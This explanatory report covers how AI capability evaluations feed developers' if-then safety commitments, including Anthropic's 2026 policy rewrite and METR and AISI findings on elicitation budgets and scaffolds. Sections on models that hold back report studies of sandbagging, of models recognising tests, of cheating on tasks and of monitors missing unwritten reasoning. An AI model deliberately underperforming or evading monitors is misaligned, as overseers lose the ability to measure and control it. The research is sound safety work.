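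They also disagreed about how much effort had moved into plans of this kind. The critic guessed about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding. The defender replied that work on evaluations began before the commitments, had always attracted more resources, and has other uses. Painter's undated talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, described setting thresholds as a common answer to what dangerous-capability evaluations are for, so the evaluations and the commitments were at least closely connected. But the critic's figures were unstable. The critic first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its scaling policy, then lowered the estimate to 15 or 20 percent.

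The record of adoption favours the defenders. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's own verdict was mixed. The company had put its level 3 safeguards in place, but the consensus it hoped for hadn't emerged.

Adoption shows that conditional commitments were politically achievable, at least when developers could set their own thresholds and run their own tests. It doesn't show that the tests are good enough, which was the critics' original complaint, or what a campaign for direct limits would have achieved with the same people and money. The critic thought direct limits had made modest progress even without that support, while the defender saw almost none.

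## The case for weakening the link between test results and consequences

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer implies a pause whenever safeguards fall behind the models. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought in hindsight that METR's early account of such policies had overestimated how well capability evaluations would inform the world about AI risk, a view close to the critics'. He wanted a company acting alone to promise less about how it would respond to an alarming test result and to publish more about the risks it saw, but he didn't want developers to have to prove more before continuing.

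### The grey zone

Anthropic originally expected other people to recognise when a model had crossed a threshold. If a model turned out to be able to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act too.

Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It wrote that the science of evaluation wasn't developed enough to provide "dispositive answers". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was high either. Karnofsky calls this range the grey zone.

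The width of the grey zone depends on how much proof each audience needs. Suppose a developer may leave its safeguards off only if its model has less than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, while governments would act only if that chance were above 90 percent. Going from 5 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 171. If a test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, an alarm from it multiplies the odds by 7. Starting from 5 percent, alarms from two such tests would raise the chance to 72 percent, and alarms from three would raise it to 95 percent. These figures hold only if the tests are independent, and quick tests of written biology knowledge mostly are not.

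The grey zone did not stop Anthropic from applying safeguards. Under its 2025 policy, doubt was a reason to apply them, and the company did so in May of that year. It had less success persuading others. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win support for global action.

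### Pressure to find that a capability is absent

Karnofsky's second argument is about the people who interpret the results. People generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves once it reached either the next weapons threshold or the threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much.

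Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he expected it to bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

An if-then commitment depends on its capability test, so an error in the test leads to an error in the safeguards. Karnofsky's argument adds that the test's reliability can also depend on the commitment. If a positive result would require people to stop their own company's work, they have a reason to interpret the evidence in the model's favor. A stricter commitment may therefore cause the company to miss dangerous capabilities more often.

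This can happen without anyone falsifying a score, because evaluators decide which tests to run, how long to search for a better prompt and what an ambiguous result means. They have the most discretion in the grey zone, where reasonable people could defend either verdict. Supporters of a science of evaluations recommend stating in advance which results would count as alarms, which would reduce that discretion.

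Whether a milder consequence protects people better depends on how much the stricter one distorts test results. Suppose a pause would prevent 90 percent of the harm from a dangerous model, while closer monitoring and a public report would prevent 50 percent. If the company recognises only 30 percent of dangerous models when the consequence is a pause, the strict rule prevents 27 percent of the harm. If it recognises 80 percent when the consequence is milder, the mild rule prevents 40 percent. The strict rule would prevent more harm than that if the company recognised more than about 44 percent of dangerous models under it.

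These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real distortion. Karnofsky's evidence is his own experience, and he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. But he was describing a weakness in his own company's risk assessment, which seems an unlikely thing to make up. If he is right that the pressure never led to an unreasonable verdict, his argument is mainly a warning about later thresholds.

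Anthropic's behaviour at less demanding thresholds is consistent with that reading. It applied the May 2025 safeguards without a clear test result, and considered the burden reasonable. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, then the next AI research threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Despite its determination, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the analysis required if a model crossed the threshold. In both cases Anthropic could act on its doubts without stopping development.

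### What changed in the policy

The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the version of July 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause | A promised delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Whose safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments | Company plans, separate from recommendations for the whole industry |
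| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A commitment for later thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI research threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, followed by a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Replacing the entire research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress because of automation |
| Risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
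| Planned improvements | Safeguards that future thresholds would require | A public roadmap of goals that are not hard commitments |

The old promise to pause was always conditional. According to GovAI, a footnote in the second and later versions of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with more modest commitments and adds stronger ones if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't lower any safeguards already in place.

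Anthropic would still delay in two cases. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it would delay until its own protection was at least as good as theirs.

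These conditions create a new measurement problem because Anthropic has to assess its own models and safeguards and also those of its competitors, to which it usually has much less access. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to determine which case applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, but leaves that decision to its own judgement.

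The Risk Reports are meant to make that judgement visible. Each report covers Anthropic's public models, and internal ones if they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company has to describe its evidence and safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. After a bad finding, the new policy requires this explanation instead of the pause required by the old one. The company can conclude that AI poses a high risk to the world and still continue, on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. If this reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

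Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026 and has met some of its roadmap goals. By April it had launched research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems. In October, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bounty programme combined, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

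The AI research threshold has been the hardest part to define. The February version described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly growth factor. If a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years.

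In July, Anthropic revised the definition again. The company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects the pace of progress to double and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes don't count. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

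This history invites suspicion because Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after saying that it was becoming difficult to rule out. The new threshold is higher, and crossing it no longer obliges Anthropic to show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. However, the company had already committed to writing sabotage reports for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the old threshold, so it wasn't simply avoiding that work.

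The other revisions since February mostly concern oversight. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must disclose when it redacts something. But it no longer has to share the unredacted version with all staff with regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees.

### Measurement, competition and politics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company could hardly build alone. Only the first is about measurement. The pressure Karnofsky describes also affects measurement, but it comes from the commercial cost of a pause.

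Perfect tests would not have removed the other two reasons. Even if Anthropic knew for certain that its model had crossed a threshold, its competitors would still be training theirs. In the policy, Anthropic attributes the new approach to a "collective action problem". If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also might not be able to build the required protection. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible" and says that reaching it will probably take help from the national security community.

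Suppose tests stay as poor as they are, but the same strict rule binds every developer. Anthropic would lose much less ground by pausing, so its staff would have less reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. The company could also treat the grey zone as dangerous, as it did in 2025. Poor tests alone are therefore a reason to act earlier. They support a weaker consequence only when combined with a claim about how others would respond.

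Karnofsky expects Anthropic to spend a long time in the grey zone, and he thinks that a company pausing alone there would look deluded and encourage its rivals. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause later, but he doubts that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance. His case for dropping the pause commitment therefore depends heavily on a political forecast, and better evaluations could change that forecast only if they produced evidence that persuades outsiders.

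### GovAI's verdict and the critics' reply

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the rewrite for GovAI, are more hopeful about the effect of a pause. They think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted others to act. A Risk Report that finds unacceptable risk but still justifies deployment would not get the same reaction. They believe dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken those policies without adopting the new reports.

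Even so, their view went from rather negative to more positive as they studied the policy. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it retained the commitment and then used the escape clause, it would be tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open admission to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also valued the reports' coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any public release. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

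Critics argue that if a company can't tell whether a model has met the condition in its own commitment, the scheme has failed, and making the consequence milder doesn't fix it. This is a strong objection to METR's original claim that such policies would halt development at the right moments, but it is weaker against the policies' other aims. Anthropic built better defences against the misuse of its models for weapons, and Karnofsky believes it wouldn't have done so without something very like its old policy.

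One reader of Karnofsky's post regretted that he had buried the statement "we can't leave this up to the companies" deep in a long text, and asked what he and Anthropic were doing about it. A defender answered that Anthropic's new policy helps prepare for legislation by disclosing risks publicly, describing what the whole industry should do and bringing in outside evaluators.

### Keeping the consequence and moving the measurement

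A developer could also deal with the pressure on staff by keeping the strict consequence and letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. An evaluator who loses nothing from a pause has less reason to explain away a worrying result. Some cases would still be ambiguous, because outsiders would have to work with the same inconclusive tests, but the people judging them would have less at stake.

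Finding independent reviewers is not simple. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisations shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy still make the decision.

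In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to accept closer scrutiny from embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company has since begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. The essay also proposes legislation that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would impose speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Such limits would restore a binding consequence and apply it to every developer.

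The Illinois audit requirement has not yet taken effect, so no developer has had to comply with it. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can make it easier to see who does this work, but registration doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's tests.

METR has already carried out a detailed outside assessment, separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, which would be late for a decision about whether to continue training.

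Readers also had to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the redactions and describe the important omissions. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

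METR's measurement was also inconclusive. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

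On 10 November, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had determined it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation was about a single model and the statement to the regulator was about where the company's research is heading.

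Under the old policy, a finding of dramatic acceleration could have forced a pause. Under Version 3.4, such a finding commits Anthropic to pursuing its roadmap goals and requires a delay only in the two cases that depend on competitors. Karnofsky had expected the company to find it easier to be honest about risk once doing so had milder consequences. The declaration fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence because METR had published its own doubts five days earlier and companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. It is also unclear whether the declaration triggers the policy's mandatory outside review. That rule applies to heavily redacted Risk Reports on models that cross the threshold, and Anthropic hasn't said that any of its current models do.

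## Can a test show that a capability is absent?

If a model breaks into a test network, that one success is enough to show it has the capability, unless it cheated or had memorised the answer. Testers can check for that by reading what it did. If the model fails, they learn only that it didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and computing budget it had in that test. To establish that the capability is absent, they would have to rule out every reasonable way of getting the model to do the task, including ways nobody has tried.

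The four responses to bad tests first diverge here. People who want a science of evaluations expect better methods to make a model's failure on a test more informative, while people who want to act early hope that a safety margin will cover the remaining error. Barnett and Thiergart deny that testers can know how large that error is. Anthropic loosened its commitments in 2026 partly because its test results had been ambiguous.

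*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability threshold is about what a model possesses, but tests measure what it exhibits, and there might always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

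Even for a single prompt, a few failures prove little. If a model fails *n* independent attempts at a task, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After five failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, and after a hundred it could still be as high as 3 percent. At 3 percent, someone who makes another hundred attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

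### What has to be true for a failure to count

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried at least as hard as anyone who might misuse the model, the test tasks were easier than the dangerous task itself, nobody will later find a technique that greatly increases what the model can do, and the model performed as well as it could.

In November 2025, METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that is unusually explicit about its assumptions. METR examined whether this model, or others that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could obtain and defend the resources to operate independently of people. It found both unlikely, as long as progress didn't break sharply from its trend.

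The assessment relied mainly on the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated this at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected an aggressive version of the past trend and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would fall short of what either danger requires.

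The table compares METR's evidence with the four assumptions. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and testers often limit how much computing a model can use by capping the number of tokens.

| Assumption | METR's evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The testers tried hard enough | It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, and two other scaffolds seemed to do worse | OpenAI might know of better techniques, though it assured METR that it had shared any that drastically improve performance |
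| The tasks were easier than the danger | Agents usually do better on tidy software tasks than in messy real settings | That difference could shrink |
| No large gain will follow | It projected the growth of past years forward by six months | A breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation could break the trend |
| The model was trying | It found no sign of deliberate failure in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning | The model could probably tell that it was in a test |

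METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true and did not verify them. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on the honesty and knowledge of the company whose model it was assessing.

METR also checked how much too low its estimate might be. Seven of the tasks were faulty, and leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. If METR had also counted as successes the runs in which the model cheated, the figure would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes. Neither change affected the conclusion, because the estimate was almost three doublings below 20 hours. When a model is that far below the dangerous level, a rule-out claim can still be correct even if the estimate has fairly large errors.

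The same report shows that a few failures can support only a weak claim. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, although three of the five attempts used an earlier version. METR needed to claim only that such models would fail more than half the time, and five failures are just about enough for that. Five failures are far too few to show that a model almost never succeeds, which is closer to what a commitment about weapons requires.

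Testers can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, which take a person up to 12 hours. Once a model passes nearly every task, the suite can't put an upper limit on its ability. METR's projected ceiling had a similar weakness, because a model near the ceiling would also have been near the limit of the test. By a method that METR considered biased upward, its suite could measure time horizons of up to about 10 hours, or about 15 and a half without the faulty tasks.

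### How much a larger budget adds

The most systematic recent evidence on elicitation comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026). They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks covered expert mathematics, academic questions, command-line tasks, software engineering and medicine.

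The models worked under much looser limits than usual. They could use 5 to 30 million tokens on each run, summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved. Each model attempted every task five times under each condition.

The third column of the table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the larger one. The last column, from a separate comparison, gives the gain from splitting the larger budget across ten independent attempts instead of spending it all on one long attempt. The researchers counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

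| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from ten shorter attempts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
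| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale | 28.3 |

HealthBench shows most clearly why a plateau in scores is weak evidence that a capability is absent. Giving the models more than 600 times the usual budget barely changed their scores, but allowing ten separate attempts raised their success rate from 50 to 78 percent. The plateau therefore showed only the limit of what longer attempts could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their experiment don't rule out larger ones with other methods.

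How much this matters for misuse depends on whether the misuser can recognise a good answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned which ones were correct, but only 9 when it didn't. The 25-point gain is more relevant to someone attacking a computer system, who can often see whether the attack worked. The 9-point gain is more relevant to a novice with ten conflicting pieces of advice about a laboratory procedure, who may have no safe way to tell which is right.

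The software gains are small partly because the comparison starts from published tests, which already allow millions of tokens on those two benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25 percent on them when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The average for mathematics is uncertain because it comes from only twelve problems.

The danger of a small budget is clearer in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models had usually stopped making progress early, so testers had good reason to think a bigger budget would not help. According to AISI, this began to change with models from November 2025. A budget that was generous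 for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next on the same test.

A fixed token budget limits agents most on long tasks. In AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the computation an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week of work takes billions. If testers stop every run at 2.5 million tokens, they cut off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most relevant to the danger being assessed.

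AISI estimated how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, using a stricter definition that requires an 80 percent success rate. For the strongest models on its cyber tasks, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The second figure is longer than any task in the suite, so it depends on a fitted curve and may well be inaccurate. Still, if a developer had set its threshold at 8-hour tasks, the same models would have been two doublings below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

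### How much better software adds

Changing the scaffold can affect a model's score as much as changing the budget. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The largest difference between scaffolds was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. A software fault spoiled some runs, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points or less.

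Starace, an independent researcher, had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The study is stronger evidence that scaffolds can matter a great deal than of the exact size of their effect.

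Other experiments found almost no effect. Readers had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the scaffolds with those products. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Anthropic's product in 50.7 percent of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with OpenAI's in only 14.5 percent. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's product from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. These products are designed for people who check in on the work, so they may not suit a test in which the model works alone.

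A larger token budget can also make little difference when a model is stuck. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its tokens on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, but substantially larger budgets improved its success rate only negligibly. The model seems to have used its tokens without getting closer to a solution.

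Testers cannot use these results to work out a single correction for weak elicitation and add it to every score. A model's score might already be close to its best, or different software might raise it by a quarter of the scale, and testers can only find out which by trying.

### Models that hold back

Everything so far assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Models can underperform selectively, and they can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run.

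A model can recognise a test without failing it on purpose. METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could identify its tests fairly easily, but found no evidence that the model had held back. METR acknowledged that this was only weak evidence that it hadn't. Part of the search relied on an automated monitor, which in an earlier trial had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of reasoning about holding back. The monitor would also miss a model that held back without reasoning about it in writing.

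Researchers study the problem with models in which they have deliberately hidden an ability, so they know in advance that it is there. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability with very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of the performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

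The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, the model performed below its true ability however many examples the researchers used. If the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, they could still recover most of the ability by rewarding the model for better answers, provided the examples weren't too poor.

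Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by having one team try to defeat the testers. That team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose in some tests, and the testers had to work out which ones. The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and flagging all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, still worse than guessing.

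Restoring the hidden performance was much easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored every underperforming model to its full performance. The team still couldn't reliably identify the underperforming models, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too.

This is better news for an if-then commitment than the score of two out of five suggests, because a developer deciding on safeguards doesn't need to know whether a model was hiding an ability or only needed an example. If one example is enough to bring out a dangerous ability, anyone who steals the weights could probably bring it out too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on examples from the test itself to remove any deliberate underperformance, without waiting to detect it.

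Teaching a model to refuse less didn't work, and neither did training it on other tests, where it was already doing its best. The second result is less encouraging than the one from 2024, when training on one type of problem often unlocked others. Testers therefore need correct answers to the very tasks they are worried about. They can get those for known software flaws, but nobody should create a complete demonstration of weapons production.

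Even the success with a single example was shown only on two underperforming models derived from the same Llama model, using tests with clear right answers. The first team had also directly trained its model to underperform, and such a model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms strategically without that training.

### Which rule-out claims have lasted

Barnett and Thiergart cite the clearest reversal, which involved GPT-4 Turbo. The model went from exploiting 5 percent of one type of software flaw to exploiting 100 percent when it was given new software and several attempts at each flaw. The model itself hadn't changed, so anyone who had read the first result as its limit would have been wrong.

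A more recent reversal is less clear-cut because the model changed between tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. It also expected scores on its simulated networks to keep rising if models could use more than the 100 million tokens it had allowed. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a newer version of Mythos Preview later solved both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. This doesn't show that the first version could have done so, but a developer that had relied on the April failure would soon have been wrong about a newer model with the same name.

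Other low results held up when testers tried hard to overturn them. METR's time horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 didn't rise significantly with the companies' own software, and the Cybench failures persisted with far more tokens. In those cases the testers had already allowed millions of tokens, or the model had stopped making progress well before its budget ran out. The low results that were overturned came from tests that used simple software or allowed only one attempt per problem, and from cybersecurity, where a model can check its own work and try again.

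This pattern gives testers some idea of which low scores to distrust, but it is weak as a general rule. It comes from a few cases, and a result may have lasted a year only because nobody tried hard to overturn it.

### Stating the effort instead

Even if testers can't honestly report that a capability is absent, they can report what they tried. For example, they might report that a named version of a model solved none of 40 tasks in five attempts at each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, two scaffolds, and fine-tuning on correct examples. That report would remain true even if someone later got the model to succeed. Readers could also compare the testers' effort with that of the people they are worried about.

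AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, so five attempts at a task cost about $50. The hypothetical attacker in Karnofsky's example has perhaps $50,000. Most of that would presumably go on materials, but even a tenth of it would pay for 500 runs. Testers who want to claim that such an attacker would fail need either many more attempts or a good reason to think that more attempts wouldn't help.

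One possible reason to think a capability is absent is that the model's score stops rising as the test budget grows. AISI recommends running tests at several budgets and plotting how success changes. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra computation stops enabling a model to complete new tasks. But the HealthBench result suggests that a curve that is flat for one method may rise with another, so testers would have to see it level off for several quite different methods.

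If a model's success rate is still rising with the token budget, developers can try to extrapolate it. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would reach 50 percent at around 650 million tokens. A developer could then ask whether anyone is likely to use that many tokens, instead of asking whether the model has the capability. But the estimate assumes that the trend continues well beyond the tested range, which is not guaranteed.

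An if-then commitment could use this kind of claim. The developer would have to apply its safeguards unless testers had tried and failed to elicit the capability with a stated amount of effort, set well above what the relevant attackers could manage. The European code takes a step in this direction by requiring testers to be at least as skilled as likely misusers, but it doesn't quantify the effort.

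Such a rule would suit the threat that if-then commitments first addressed, which was a person of ordinary skill and limited money using a model hosted by its developer. It would work less well against government specialists, whose effort outsiders cannot measure. Skill is also hard to express in tokens or dollars, since one clever scaffold may improve results more than a thousandfold increase in budget would. For a model that acts on its own, the effort of human attackers is the wrong comparison.

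Effort-bounded claims also go out of date. As computation gets cheaper, the same $50,000 pays for more attempts, and other people's discoveries make each attempt more effective. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the test every few months and add safeguards when the claim no longer holds. A developer that publishes the weights has to test at a level of effort that will still be out of attackers' reach years later.

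## Did tests give clear answers when models neared the thresholds?

By 2025, the leading models were close enough to some thresholds in biology, long autonomous projects, and cybersecurity that developers could no longer use easy tests to rule out danger. The cybersecurity results were the clearest, because a working attack is direct evidence that a model can attack. In the other two areas the results were ambiguous, and the outcome depended on how each developer treated its doubts.

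### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under its level 3 safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Under its 2025 policy, that uncertainty was a reason to apply them.

Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, but it expected a later one might. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing the safeguards then. They were therefore ready when the evidence became unclear, and Anthropic didn't have to choose between delaying the release and releasing the model without them.

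The safeguards included classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model's weights. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level of protection. It could still argue convincingly that the model was below the higher threshold, although it could no longer do so for the lower one.

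Better tests could have changed this decision only by showing convincingly that the risk was low. Anthropic would then not have needed the classifiers, which sometimes block harmless questions. If the tests had shown high risk, Anthropic would have applied the same safeguards. A wider safety margin would have brought the safeguards in earlier, perhaps for Sonnet 3.7. The ambiguity did little damage here because the policy required the same safeguards whether the risk was high or uncertain, and because Anthropic was able to put them in place.

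### What a laboratory trial added

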